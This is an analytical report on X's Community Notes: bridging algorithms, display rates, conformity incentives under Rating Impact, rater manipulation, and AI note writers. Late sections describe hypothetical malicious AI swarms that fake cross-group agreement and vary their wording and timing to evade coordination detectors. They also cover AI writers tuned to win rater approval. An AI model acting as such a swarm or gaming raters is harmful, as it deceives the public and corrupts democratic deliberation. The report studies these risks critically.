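X displayed notes about scams four times as often as notes about immigration. These rates don't show how many of the hidden notes were accurate. People may write worse notes on political subjects, and notes about scams are often easy to check. Other studies suggest that quality is only part of the explanation. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) compared the algorithm's line with independent measures of ideology. Andreou and Sirivianos report that this study covered 13 countries and found that the system acted too little on polarizing posts around elections. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, reported that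 X never displayed 74% of the notes about the 2024 US presidential election that the group judged accurate.

The same problem affects news feeds. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, a 2024 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues explored bridging in data on 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. A simple version of bridging could improve the quality of the sources among the top-ranked links, but could also move links about controversial topics down the ranking.

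"Censors" is a strong word for this, since a link that moves down the ranking is still available, though it loses much of its audience if few people scroll far enough to see it. The two findings may also overlap. If reputable outlets supply many of the links on uncontroversial subjects, average source quality could rise partly because the mix of subjects changed. An operator could check this by comparing source quality within each topic before and after the ranking change.

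### How few notes appear, and how late

Bertani and colleagues report that about 13% of posts with at least one note ever display one, and that a displayed note appears an average of 26 hours after the post. Those figures draw on a dataset of the program's first four years, ending in January 2025, which Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025) compiled in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*.

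More recent estimates are similar, but many count notes instead of posts. In the June 2026 data, X had displayed 10.85% of the notes with enough ratings for Andreou and Sirivianos to include. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that the figure is around 10% and declining. If X displays one of the four notes on a post, a count of posts records one success out of one, while a count of notes records one out of four, so an operator should not compare the two kinds of figure.

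Estimates of delay also differ, partly because a few very late notes raise the average. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, cite a median of 18.1 hours. The same paper gives a half-life of 6.25 hours for reposts, so an average post gets half its reposts in that time. If reposting keeps slowing at the same rate, about 87% of reposts have happened before the median note arrives. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research in which a displayed note cut reposts by nearly half. A note that halved the remaining 13% would prevent only about 7% of the post's total reposts. This calculation is rough because some posts spread for days, but it explains how notes can work well on the people who see them and still do little to stop a rumor.

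Notes on X can also fail to appear because too few people have rated them. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that 54% of undecided notes have fewer than the ten ratings that a note needs in practice to be displayed. Those ratings are too few to show whether the two sides would agree. Anyone who reports a low agreement rate should separate items that people disagreed about from items that hardly anyone rated.

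Some notes should not appear. The most heavily annotated post in the four-year dataset was Donald Trump's mugshot, which he posted in August 2023 with the words "Election Interference" and "Never Surrender!" None of its 90 notes reached helpful status. People could reasonably disagree about whether a slogan needs a correction. Contributors also write notes just to say that a post needs no note. *Fact-check?* (2026) explains that notes classifying a post as "not misleading" have been ineligible for helpful status since March 2022. X can therefore display agreement that a post is misleading but not that it is accurate.

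Reusing notes could shorten the delay. X already shows some notes on other posts that contain the same image or video. Arora and colleagues tested whether this could work for written claims and across platforms. They took 340 claims that had received helpful notes on X and found 140 of them in 916 posts on Bluesky. Almost half of those posts appeared after the note on X had earned helpful status, so Bluesky could have shown it immediately. But in a separate test where software matched notes to posts, about 27% of the matches paired a note with a post it did not fit. People on X had agreed that the note was helpful on the original post, and their agreement does not carry over to a post the note doesn't fit.

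### The case for bridging as a way to correct falsehoods

Peng and Grimmelmann (2024), in *Rescuing Counterspeech*, defend bridging as a way to make counterspeech work. Counterspeech means answering false or misleading speech with more speech instead of removing it. They imagine a false claim that group A tends to believe and group B tends to doubt. If only A likes a reply, it probably supports the claim. If only B likes it, the reply may be accurate but probably won't change minds in A. If both groups like it, B's approval suggests that it corrects the claim, and A's approval suggests that believers find it persuasive. They conclude that counterspeech can correct misinformation in a polarized setting if and only if it bridges.

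On this view, the Los Angeles notes would have done little good even if X had displayed them, because the people who believed the rumor had already rejected them. That is plausible for committed believers, but many readers belong to neither group, and someone who knew nothing about the count could have learned the real numbers from a note that only one side liked. A correction can therefore be useful without bridging. Even a bridging note may not persuade believers, because the raters are volunteers and may be easier to convince than other people who share their politics.

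Peng and Grimmelmann also argue that bridging respects readers, because it adds information instead of removing posts and lets users instead of the company choose corrections. This may help explain why people accept the notes. ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, found that notes appear to be widely trusted across the political spectrum. ISD thinks the features that earn this trust also limit the system on polarizing subjects. Peng and Grimmelmann accept that the system is slow to stop early spread and that people might be able to manipulate it.

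Displayed notes appear to change behavior. In company tests that Mohammadi and colleagues cite, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or share the posts. But other work they cite found that replies to a post expressed 13.2% more anger and 16.0% more moral outrage after a note appeared. A platform that judged the system by the civility of replies might conclude that it should show fewer notes.

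Peng and Grimmelmann's argument is about corrections, and it does not justify ranking a whole feed by the same score. The council needs to see the mother's post about her son whether or not it persuades people who support the police.

### Ranking within topics

Milli and colleagues suggest that a platform may need to make bridging topic-aware if it wants to keep showing a range of topics. It could, for example, compare each post only with others on the same subject.

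Suppose the town forum scores each post by its approval in whichever group likes it less. Three posts about the library score 80, 70 and 60, and three about police stops score 50, 30 and 10. If the top of the page has room for two posts, ranking by raw score shows two about the library. If the forum first subtracts each topic's average, which is 70 for the library and 30 for police stops, the best police post leads with +20 and the best library post follows with +10. Residents then see both subjects, including the police post that opponents object to least.

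The result depends on how the council defines the topics. In the earlier example, the mother's post scored 20, while a post saying that everyone wants a safe town scored 60. If both count as posts about policing, the mother's post still ranks lower. If "complaints about police stops" is a separate topic, her post is compared only with other complaints and may rank first. The council could keep dividing topics to protect more posts, but if every post had its own topic, every adjusted score would be zero and the posts could not be ranked. People would also learn to word their posts to fit an easier topic.

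Someone also has to decide how much space each topic deserves. Giving the library and the police equal space would be a political choice. So would allocating space in proportion to the number of posts, since a group could post more to get more room. The council could ask residents what they want to read about, but a majority might vote to hear less about police stops.

Topic-aware ranking helps less with corrections, because a feed has to show something, while a fact-checking system can withhold every note. The council could lower the threshold for notes about elections. In the example where people were a little fairer, a threshold of 0.30 would display the accurate note, which scored 0.35, and withhold the false one, which scored 0.25. But if people rate purely by allegiance, both notes score 0.25, and any threshold will display both or withhold both. The council would then need evidence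 from outside the ratings, such as the official vote count. X already runs separate models for some topics, but displayed only 7.4% of the notes on elections.

The groups can also change with the topic. People who disagree about immigration may agree about vaccines. The Community Notes formula places everyone on one line, a choice X made to avoid fitting noise in the data. Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one line was enough by hiding some ratings and predicting them. A second line reduced the error by 6%, and a third reduced it by another 0.3%. They interpret the first line as left and right in politics, and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets.

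The second line makes a large difference to which notes appear. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X displayed 71.5% of those that also caused the least disagreement on the second line and 11.7% of those that caused the most. Adding a second line to the model would not by itself display more of the notes that caused the most disagreement, because their helpfulness was low in both versions. X would also have to decide whether to require agreement across both lines, which would display fewer notes, or across either one, which would display more.

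### Groups too small to form a side

Any method that looks for the largest divisions can overlook a small group. *Bridging Systems* warned that a prejudice shared by left and right could be mistaken for common ground, and the formula shows how this could happen.

Suppose 500 residents rate a note saying that a new pedestrian crossing is safe for everyone. The town's two political camps have 240 raters each, and all of them give the note 0.9. The other 20 raters use wheelchairs and give it 0 because the curb is too high for them. Their politics vary, so dividing raters into left and right does not separate them out. The note's average rating is 0.86. With a global mean of 0.25, its helpfulness is about 0.61, so it easily passes.

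The council could treat wheelchair users as a third group and give all three groups equal weight. The average would fall to 0.60 and helpfulness to 0.35, so the note would not appear. Now suppose wheelchair users write a note warning about the curb and give it 1.0, while the two camps see no need for it and give it 0.3. Its helpfulness is about 0.08 under the ordinary formula and 0.28 with three equal groups. In this example, equal weight lets a small group block a false reassurance but doesn't get that group's warning displayed.

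Adding groups also makes agreement harder to reach. If each group approves 80% of notes, independently of the others, two groups both approve 64% of them. With ten groups, all ten approve only about 11%. The council would have to decide which groups count, and those it left out would have no special protection. Small groups produce less reliable averages. When a group of 20 people has the same total weight as a group of 240, each member of the smaller group counts 12 times as much, which gives outsiders a strong reason to pretend to belong to it.

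Small language communities may simply have too few raters. Notes in Greek typically received 19 ratings, compared with 37 for notes in all languages. X displayed 7.8% of Greek notes, compared with 10.85% of notes overall. Andreou and Sirivianos estimated what these display rates would be if notes in each language had the same spread of ratings as notes overall. The estimated Greek rate rose to 11.7%, and among the ten language communities they studied, only Hindi stayed below the overall rate. For most of these communities, recruiting more raters would probably help more than changing the formula.

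Adding more raters would not help the wheelchair users if nearly all the new raters could climb the curb. The council should publish approval separately for any group that an issue particularly affects, if the group is large enough to protect its members' privacy. It also needs a way to act on warnings that few people support, such as sending someone to measure the curb.

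## Rewarding people for agreeing with the consensus

An operator also has to decide whose ratings to trust, whatever formula combines them. Community Notes does this partly by checking whether a person's earlier ratings matched the outcomes its algorithm eventually reached. By that standard, the 20 wheelchair users in the crossing example were wrong, because they rated the note 0 and it appeared anyway. To keep their standing, they can rate the next such note more favorably or not rate it at all, and either would make the town look more united.

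### How Rating Impact works

In September 2022, Twitter introduced a score called Rating Impact. New contributors start at zero and can write notes once they reach five, according to Twitter's *Birdwatch getting new onboarding process more visible notes*. The score depends on how contributors rate notes that don't yet have a status, according to a Twitter statement quoted by Social Media Today. It rises if a rating matches the status the note later gets, and falls if the rating is the opposite of that status. Contributors who can write notes lose that right if at least three of their five latest notes end up "not helpful."

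Suppose a newcomer marks seven notes helpful, and six of them later appear while the seventh gets a "not helpful" label. If each match adds a point and each mismatch removes one, the newcomer has five points and can start writing notes. Someone who rates ten notes that never get a status still has zero. Newcomers therefore gain more by rating notes that are likely to get a status. X displays notes about scams far more often than notes about elections, so a newcomer who wants to start writing soon would do better to rate notes about scams.

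A rule like this makes sense because anyone who meets the entry requirements can join, some of them will be careless or hostile, and Twitter has no set of correct answers to test them against. Contributors can't copy a result that doesn't exist yet. A note needs support from both sides to appear, so agreeing with the outcome is not quite the same as agreeing with the majority. In a December 2022 post quoted in BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* (2022), Community Notes announced that the rule had raised average note quality so much that it would apply to everyone, but it gave no figures.

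Agreement also affects whether a person's ratings count at all. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* describes a separate filter based on the share of a person's eligible ratings that matched the final status. The second round of scoring excludes anyone below 0.66, so someone with 30 eligible ratings needs at least 20 matches. Rating a note helpful when other raters overwhelmingly consider it abusive has the same effect as losing ten matches.

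The documentation has special provisions for notes written before 18 May 2022, which suggests that this filter is older than Rating Impact. If so, contributors already had something to gain by agreeing before September, although losing the right to write notes is much easier to notice.

### What happened after the rule

In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared ratings before and after 1 October 2022, by which time they assume the rule had begun to take effect. Their main data run from June 2022 to May 2023. X does not publish the positions its algorithm assigns to people and notes, so they reconstructed them by running its published code on the ratings week by week. They call the smaller of the two camps the minority, whatever its politics.

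| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Raters in the smaller camp | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| Correlation between alignment and rating | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Posts with a helpful note, controversial topics | 6.1% | 12.6% |
| Posts with a helpful note, other topics | 6.2% | 19.9% |

The first row could change just because different people joined. The second row avoids this because it covers only people who rated notes in both periods, 1,202 in all. Alignment is the rater's position multiplied by the note's position, so a correlation near 1 means that people mostly rate by side. After the rule, a person's side predicted their ratings much less well.

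Helpful notes became more common on both controversial and uncontroversial topics, but they increased more on uncontroversial ones. Over the first 12 weeks, the gap widened by about 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 16).

The researchers also looked at what 1,052 earlier contributors chose to rate. Among those in the smaller camp, the share of ratings that went to controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to everyone else. Their total number of ratings did not fall, and may have risen slightly. Because they kept taking part but moved to other subjects, a count of active users would not show the change.

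Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret these results as strategic conformity, meaning that people rated to match the expected outcome. The results fit that interpretation, but several other things changed at the same time as the rule.

Twitter relaxed its criteria for a helpful note around the time of the rule. That probably explains why the figures rose for both kinds of topic, and it could also have widened the gap. Suppose 14 of every 100 notes about scams and 6 of every 100 about elections had just missed the old criteria. If Twitter displayed all of them under the relaxed criteria, the gap would widen by 8 points even if nobody rated differently.

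A second test makes this less likely to be the full explanation. The researchers also defined controversial notes as those that divided raters most, rather than by topic. The share of those notes rated helpful fell from 14.3% to 8.0%, and a looser standard would not by itself cause a fall. But the 14.3% figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from about 7% to 33%.

The topic labels are rough too. The main classifier left 64% of notes without a topic, and agreed with two alternatives based on language models only about 11% of the time. The researchers sorted the topics by hand, and counted the Messi–Ronaldo football debate as controversial but climate as uncontroversial. Still, under all three classifiers, controversial notes declined relative to the others.

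A bigger problem is that, for almost all of the 12-week window, earlier contributors did not need the score that was supposed to be changing their behavior. According to the post that BGR quotes, from September only new contributors had to earn the right to write. Twitter extended the requirement to earlier contributors on 21 December, and the window ended around 24 December.

The comparison between the two groups also fits poorly with the conformity reading. Between October and January, the share of earlier contributors who were in the smaller camp fell from 31.4% to 24.8%. Among people who joined after the rule began, and did need the score, the share barely changed, from 50.3% to 49.5%. Alimohammadi and colleagues argue that earlier contributors changed because they had lived through the new policy. Newcomers could have conformed from the first day and so shown no later shift, but then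 it is hard to explain why half of them were in the smaller camp. The fall among earlier contributors was also smaller with a 2025 version of X's code, at 3.0 points instead of 6.6.

Earlier contributors may have adapted anyway, because they disliked seeing a low score or expected the rule to reach them. They also faced other changes. Twitter was admitting more contributors, and from 6 October everyone in the United States could see displayed notes. Elon Musk bought the company later that month, and the country held midterm elections in November. Any of these could have changed who rated notes and which notes they rated.

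### A model of conformity

Alimohammadi and colleagues also built a model of how such a rule would affect honest people. Each contributor has a private view of a note and a guess about the consensus. Departing from either one has a cost:

> cost = *p* × (report − private view)² + (1 − *p*) × (report − expected consensus)²

Here *p* is a number from 0 to 1 that says how much weight the person gives to their own view. The cost is lowest where its slope is zero, which means

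> *p* × (report − private view) + (1 − *p*) × (report − expected consensus) = 0

Because *p* and 1 − *p* add up to 1, this rearranges to

> report = *p* × private view + (1 − *p*) × expected consensus

Suppose an east-side resident would privately rate a note 0.2 but expects the consensus to be 0.9. If *p* is 0.4, the resident reports 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.62. That is above the 0.5 assigned to "somewhat helpful", so a resident who thinks the note is nearly useless ends up giving it mild approval.

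A west-side resident whose private view is 0.9 reports 0.9. The two private views are 0.7 apart, but the reports differ by only 0.28. A polarization score based on ratings would fall by 60% without either person changing their mind.

The researchers assume that *p* is lower on controversial notes, because people worry more about ending up on the wrong side. If *p* were 0.9, the same resident would report 0.27, close to the truth. The assumption is plausible, but they did not measure *p* for anyone.

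If everyone reports honestly, the estimates of helpfulness get closer to the true values as the numbers of raters and notes grow. The researchers prove that if people conform, at least one note's estimate converges to the wrong value, and recruiting more raters does not correct it.

Conformity can even get a one-sided note past the bridging formula. Note B in the earlier example stayed hidden because the smaller side gave it only 0.1. If that side expects a consensus of 0.9 and *p* is 0.4, it reports 0.58 instead. Helpfulness then rises from 0.25 to 0.49, and X would display Note B as supported by both sides.

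The model also predicts that the smaller camp will look smaller than it is. A person's estimated position is a blend of their true position and a constant for the pull of the consensus. Suppose the smaller camp is below zero, and the blend is 60% true position and 40% a constant of 0.3. Someone at −0.1 then appears at +0.06, and the software counts them in the majority.

How far this applies to Community Notes depends on what consensus people expect, which the model doesn't specify. Someone who understood bridging would expect Note B to stay undecided. Since nobody loses points over an undecided note, that person would have no reason to rate it more favorably than they think it deserves. The example holds only if people on the smaller side expect the note to appear, perhaps because it looks popular.

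One of the paper's results also fits the model less well than it seems to. After the rule, the algorithm's error in predicting ratings for the following week rose by 76%. The researchers take this as another sign of strategic rating. But conformity pulls ratings together, which should make them easier to predict. With *p* at 0.4, the random part of people's ratings grows only if their guesses about the consensus have more than 2.3 times the variance of the noise in their private judgments. An influx of new raters and unfamiliar subjects might explain the larger error just as well.

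### What convergence does to a group's accuracy

Agreement would be less of a worry if people who influenced each other also got closer to the truth. *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) tested this with 144 people, who estimated the answer to each factual question five times in a row. Between rounds, they saw the average of the other answers, all the other answers, or nothing, depending on the condition. Participants earned money for accuracy, not for agreeing.

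When people could see each other's answers, their estimates converged, but the group's estimate did not improve. The true answer also ended up closer to the edge of the range of estimates, so the group would have been more likely to mislead an outsider who consulted it. People became more confident even though they were no more accurate.

In an invented example, four people guess that a street with 80 parking spaces has 60, 90, 130 and 160. After seeing their average, 110, each moves three-quarters of the way toward it, to 97.5, 105, 115 and 122.5. The average is still 110, so the group is as wrong as before. But the original guesses fell on both sides of 80, and now every guess is too high. An outsider could have used the original disagreement to judge how uncertain the answer was.

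In this example, convergence would help someone who had to rely on one member of the group, because the average person was off by 40 spaces before and by 30 afterward. An operator who combines ratings relies on the whole group, though, and gains nothing from the change.

Estimating a number in a laboratory differs from judging a political note, and early raters cannot see a running tally because Community Notes holds back its rating data for 48 hours. But Rating Impact gives raters a reason to agree for the sake of agreeing, which the participants in the experiment did not have.

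### An earlier fall in polarization

Rating Impact was the second large change to the system that year. Bertani and colleagues studied the first, the switch to bridging in February. They compared the eight months before it with the seven months after, using data on 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors.

After Twitter stopped letting majorities decide a note's status, raters and notes moved away from two opposing clusters. The shift was gradual, as one would expect if people were learning how the new system worked. Twitter had put a banner in the rating screen explaining the new rule.

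The researchers also checked this with a network of who rated whom. They kept a link between two contributors only if the ratings were clearly positive or clearly negative and there was enough evidence, which in practice meant at least two ratings that agreed. They then divided everyone into two camps so that as few links as possible were negative within a camp or positive between camps.

The alignment score compares the number of misplaced links with the number in networks where the same positive and negative signs are assigned at random. For every 100 misplaced links in the random networks, the real network had 26 before the switch and 35 afterward. The score therefore fell from 0.74 to 0.65, even as negative links rose from 32% to 39% of the total.

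That combination is close to what supporters of constructive conflict hope for. It also looks less like conformity than the later changes do, because people trying to please everyone would probably not become harsher. But it could have other causes, such as Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which began four days before the switch. Arguments about the war may not have followed the old party lines.

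Some of the evidence also covers only the people the system kept. In the first period, 2,196 of 6,155 raters passed the filters for scoring, compared with 2,171 of 12,813 in the second. Most of the others probably had too few ratings, but one of the filters removes people who often disagree with the consensus. A platform that removes dissenters before measuring polarization will tend to find less of it. The network is better evidence here because the researchers built it from the raw ratings.

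Bertani and colleagues suspect that the Rating Impact reward contributes to the extra negativity. Contributors can mark a note "not helpful" after spotting one obvious flaw, but marking it "helpful" requires checking that the sources support the claim. Negative ratings would then be the easier way to earn points.

The dates make this unlikely. The second period lasted seven months and ended on 30 September 2022, so Rating Impact existed for at most the last month. If the negative share had stayed at 32% through August, and the links were spread evenly over the months, about 81% of September's links would have had to be negative to bring the whole period to 39%. The increase was also larger, reaching 0.446, among people who had been contributors before the switch, who did not need the score to write notes until December.

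A weaker version of the explanation could still be true if the older filter on agreement was already pushing people toward easy negative ratings. Recalculating the result without September would show how much it depends on that month. Until somebody does this, it is better to treat the cause of the harsher ratings under bridging as unknown.

### Telling cohesion from conformity

Raters' positions moved closer together after bridging in March and again after Rating Impact in October. Researchers described the first shift as less partisan behavior and the second as suppressed disagreement. Neither study could observe what contributors thought privately, so both inferred it from other signs.

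The reverse result is ambiguous in the same way. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* found that like-minded and dissimilar raters judged displayed notes quite differently. The paper suggests that opponents may be removing poor notes that should not have appeared, or may be rating by ideology or in coordination.

An operator who sees polarization fall can look for evidence on which the two readings disagree.

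| What to check | If people judge more fairly | If people rate to match the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings that earn no points | Sides are as close as in scored ratings | Sides are further apart |
| Who moved | Often both sides | Mostly the smaller side |
| Contested subjects | The smaller side keeps rating them | The smaller side avoids them |
| Accuracy of displayed notes | Improves | Stays the same or gets worse |

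The first and most direct check would be for X to tell contributors that a random tenth of their ratings will not affect their score, and to mark those ratings on the screen. In the model, if both sides expect the same consensus, the gap between them in scored ratings divided by the gap in unscored ratings equals *p*. Gaps of 0.28 and 0.70 would give 0.4, which means people were putting most of the weight on the expected outcome. Equal gaps would give 1, and X could be more confident that the sides had really moved closer. The check works only if contributors believe that the marked ratings will not affect their score.

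X already has something similar, because ratings made after a note gets its status earn no Rating Impact. A researcher could compare how each side rates a note before and after that point, but the results would be harder to interpret because late raters know the note's status and may be reacting to it.

The later change fits the conformity column on the second and third checks, because the smaller camp shrank and moved toward the center, and its members turned away from contested subjects. This avoidance does not prove that they misreported their views. A contributor who wants points has reason to skip subjects where notes rarely get a status, even while rating everything else honestly. That distinction would matter less to the town council than the result, which is that fewer people from the smaller side judge the notes where their ratings are most needed.

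There is very little evidence on accuracy. Bertani and colleagues had outside evaluators judge 160 notes, with ten people rating each one. The average rating rose from 15.5 before bridging to 28.8 afterward on a scale from −100 to +100, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size. They drew the notes at random, regardless of status, so the test measures what contributors wrote, not which notes the algorithm chose. The evaluators also judged whether notes seemed helpful, not whether they were true. Community Notes' claim about quality after Rating Impact is also relevant, but outsiders cannot assess it without figures.

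The council could run the accuracy check on a small scale. If its forum introduced a score like Rating Impact, someone could take 50 displayed notes from before the change and 50 from after it, hide the dates, and check the claims against town records. This could reveal whether notes had become less accurate even as members agreed more, which no agreement score could show.

### Rewarding consistency instead

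Alimohammadi and colleagues propose a four-step method for judging raters by how predictable they are, given their position, instead of by how often they match the outcome.

1. Fit the usual formula to all the ratings.
2. For each rating, subtract the formula's prediction from what the person actually gave.
3. Square these errors and average them for each person.
4. Fit the formula again, weighting each person by 1 divided by that average.

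Suppose Ana often rejects notes that most people like, but the formula predicts her ratings from her position and misses by 0.1 each time. Her average squared error is 0.01, so her weight is 100. Ben usually sides with the majority but is erratic, and the formula misses his four ratings by 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5. His average squared error is 0.17, so his weight is about 6. A rule based on agreement would favor Ben, but this one gives Ana about 17 times as much influence.

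The researchers tested the method on ratings from mid-2023 to mid-2024, using each week's data to predict the next week's ratings. The median error fell by 28%, but the mean error fell by only 5.7%, so the method probably improved typical predictions without reducing the large errors much. The researchers also expect better predictions to get notes displayed sooner, because the algorithm would need fewer ratings, but they did not measure this.

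A method can predict ratings well without displaying accurate notes. A partisan who always votes with one side is very predictable, and fake accounts that follow a script would be too. Someone who usually votes with their side but occasionally approves a good note from opponents is less predictable. Bridging depends on such people, but the method could lower their weight because they are open to persuasion.

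It isn't clear that the method would stop people from conforming, either. The proof that it gives the best estimates assumes everybody already reports honestly, and Alimohammadi and colleagues say its effect on incentives is a separate question. All the ratings in their test came from people rating under the existing rule. Even if the weights changed, the right to write would still depend on agreement unless the operator changed that too.

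Consistency weighting would reduce the influence of the wheelchair users in the crossing example. The formula uses only political positions, so it predicts that they will rate the note about 0.86, like everyone else, but they rate it 0. If one of them had nine other ratings with errors of 0.1, this rating would raise their average squared error from 0.01 to about 0.08 and cut their weight from 100 to about 12. The method protects a minority whose disagreement the formula can predict, but it treats people who know something the formula leaves out as bad raters.

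A more general principle from the research on crowd judgments that Alimohammadi and colleagues review is to evaluate people against targets they do not determine themselves. The town forum could decide who may write notes by testing residents on old notes whose claims the council has since checked. Such tests tend to cover easy facts, because disputed claims are harder to settle, and residents would have to trust whoever chose the notes. The council should include some notes that most raters got wrong. The crossing would make a good test once the council has measured the curb.

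## Guarding against faked agreement

A test on old notes would show the council which residents judge well, but it would not detect one person running several accounts or a group that agreed beforehand how to vote. An agreement score makes approved notes more visible, so anyone who wants an audience has a reason to fake approval.

Faked agreement can come from three sources, which call for different defenses. Coordinated raters are real people who agree in advance how to rate, and the score counts each of them as if they had judged alone. Fake accounts let one operator pose as many people, because the score counts each account as a separate person. AI writers can win approval without voting, because their developers can tune them to produce text that real people are likely to approve. A platform that publishes its past ratings, as X does, provides data for that tuning.

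### What bridging costs a manipulator

Suppose 50 people from each side of town rate a note, and the forum displays any note that averages at least 0.65. The forum could average all the ratings together, which is close to majority voting, or give each side's average equal weight, which is a simplified version of bridging.

One side rates a misleading note 0.9 and the other rates it 0.1. Both sides rate a second, accurate note 0.7. The table shows how many extra ratings a manipulator needs to change each result.

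| Aim | Plain average | Sides weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Display the misleading note | 43 top ratings from anyone | 25 top ratings, all from the opposing side |
| Block the accurate note | 8 zero ratings from anyone | 9 zero ratings from one side |

With bridging, extra approval from the friendly side cannot get the misleading note displayed. Even if that side's average rose to 1.0, the combined score would be only 0.55. The manipulator needs accounts that the software classifies as opponents, and those accounts must first build a record of rating as opponents do. Bridging therefore makes each useful account harder to create, even though the manipulator needs fewer of them in this example.

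It gives much less protection against blocking. A rule that requires both sides to approve gives each side something close to a veto, so nine people can rate openly with their own side and still keep the accurate note hidden.

### How small a group can block notes

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, measured this weakness by running X's published code on simulated ratings. Each simulation had 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes, with ratings distributed as in X's data. The researchers had generated the notes, so they knew which ones were helpful. They then made some of the raters mark down helpful notes.

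When bad raters targeted only notes that leaned one way, helpful notes on that side began to disappear once about 5% of raters were bad. At about 20%, the algorithm displayed none of them, while notes leaning the other way were unaffected. Polarization and selective rating among the honest raters made the attack easier. Depending on the combination of the two, hiding 90% of the targeted helpful notes took between 5% and 19% bad raters.

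Bad raters who marked down every helpful note could hide all of those notes, without coordinating, when they made up only about 12% of raters. X's filter for raters who often disagree with the outcome worked well while there were few bad raters. Above about 12%, they changed the outcomes themselves, so their ratings no longer appeared to disagree with them.

These attacks were simulated rather than observed on X, and the simulated bad raters could tell which notes were helpful. The percentages are also hard to translate into numbers of people. X's data from June 2025 included about 1.15 million raters, and 5% of that is nearly 58,000. But a typical note gets only a few dozen ratings, so a much smaller group could make up a large share of its raters. The simulations distributed bad raters at random, so the results don't show how well a group that targeted a single note would do.

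Even in the baseline simulation, with no bad raters and no polarization, the algorithm failed to display 30–40% of helpful notes, so one missing note is poor evidence of an attack.

### Fake accounts and AI swarms

Twitter expected coordinated manipulation when it designed the Community Notes pilot, and it required every contributor to have a unique, verified phone number. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that AI makes it much cheaper to run accounts that seem independent.

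"How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy" defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep the same identities over time, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Detectors usually look for accounts whose behavior is too similar to be a coincidence, so a swarm that varies its wording and posting times might escape them.

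Agreement scores are threatened by what Schroeder and colleagues call "synthetic consensus". Agents could join communities on different sides of a dispute, express the same opinion in each community's style, and like posts that support it. The opinion would then appear to have the broad support that bridging rewards.

That is a forecast, and the article calls such harms conditional. The evidence it cites is narrower:

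- Language models have changed people's deeply held beliefs in laboratory studies.
- Deepfakes appeared in 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States.
- A pro-Kremlin network called "Pravda" duplicated articles across hundreds of domains, apparently so that AI models would absorb them.

None of these is a swarm faking agreement, and the article gives no example of a network with all the features in its definition. In Russia's large, human-run Twitter campaign of 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the campaign also aimed to spread distrust, and that AI removes limits on cost and speed that held back human operators. They may be right, but posting more cheaply does not guarantee a wider audience.

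Fake accounts can change a rating system's score, though, if the software counts them, even if no resident reads what they write. Whether they persuade anyone is therefore mostly irrelevant to the rating.

### How X admits AI writers

X has let developers run AI note writers since September 2025. It labels their notes as AI-generated, and only people rate them. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed this division of labor. Because people do the rating, the approval these notes receive is real, unlike approval from fake accounts. The concern is how heavily the notes are selected before people see them.

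*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, a paper by X's staff, describes how X screens new AI writers. Each writer submits trial notes, and X checks the latest 50. At least 95% must have working links, and a classifier must find at least 98% free of harassment and abuse. Another model predicts whether raters will find each note helpful, based on whether it addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. Writers whose notes score too low cannot publish. Of the 65 accounts that started this process, 32 published notes and 19 were still active.

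X then limits output by "hit rate", which is the number of displayed notes minus the number rated not helpful, divided by all the writer's notes that count. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. Human writers, who don't face this limit, would average about 1% on a similar measure.

The largest AI writer is X's own Community Writer, whose code is public. For each post, two models draft up to three notes each, and the software keeps whichever of each model's drafts has the best predicted reception. Other models then reject drafts that seem unlikely to succeed, partly by comparing them with the writer's 100 latest displayed notes and 100 latest failures. In June 2026, its largest feed contained 682,889 posts. Community Writer drafted notes for 76,787 of them and submitted notes on 8,981, and 946 of those ended up with a displayed note.

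The software also deletes notes that are rated poorly, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but it could distort an agreement score. If 10 of a writer's 100 notes appear and the software deletes 60 others, the success rate is 10% of all the notes submitted but 25% of those that remain. X counts deleted notes when it sets a writer's quota, and the town should count them in any agreement rate it publishes.

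### How many notes AI writes, and how people rate them

Purnell (2026) examined 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026 in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study for the R Street Institute. AI wrote 7.4% of these notes and 13.9% of the displayed ones. Purnell expected AI to write perhaps 10–20% of all notes by the middle of 2026, but the share grew much faster. In the first three weeks of May, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of displayed notes, according to the news site Indicator. In June, Community Writer alone wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones, according to X.

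In Purnell's data, X displayed AI notes about twice as often as human ones, with an advantage on every main topic.

| Topic | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| All notes | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Politics | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| War and conflict | 13.2% | 7.1% |
| Celebrities and entertainment | 22.2% | 11.2% |
| Satire and jokes | 25.9% | 6.6% |

This doesn't mean that AI writes notes twice as good, because the two groups cover different posts. AI writers choose from posts that users have already flagged, while people can write about any post.

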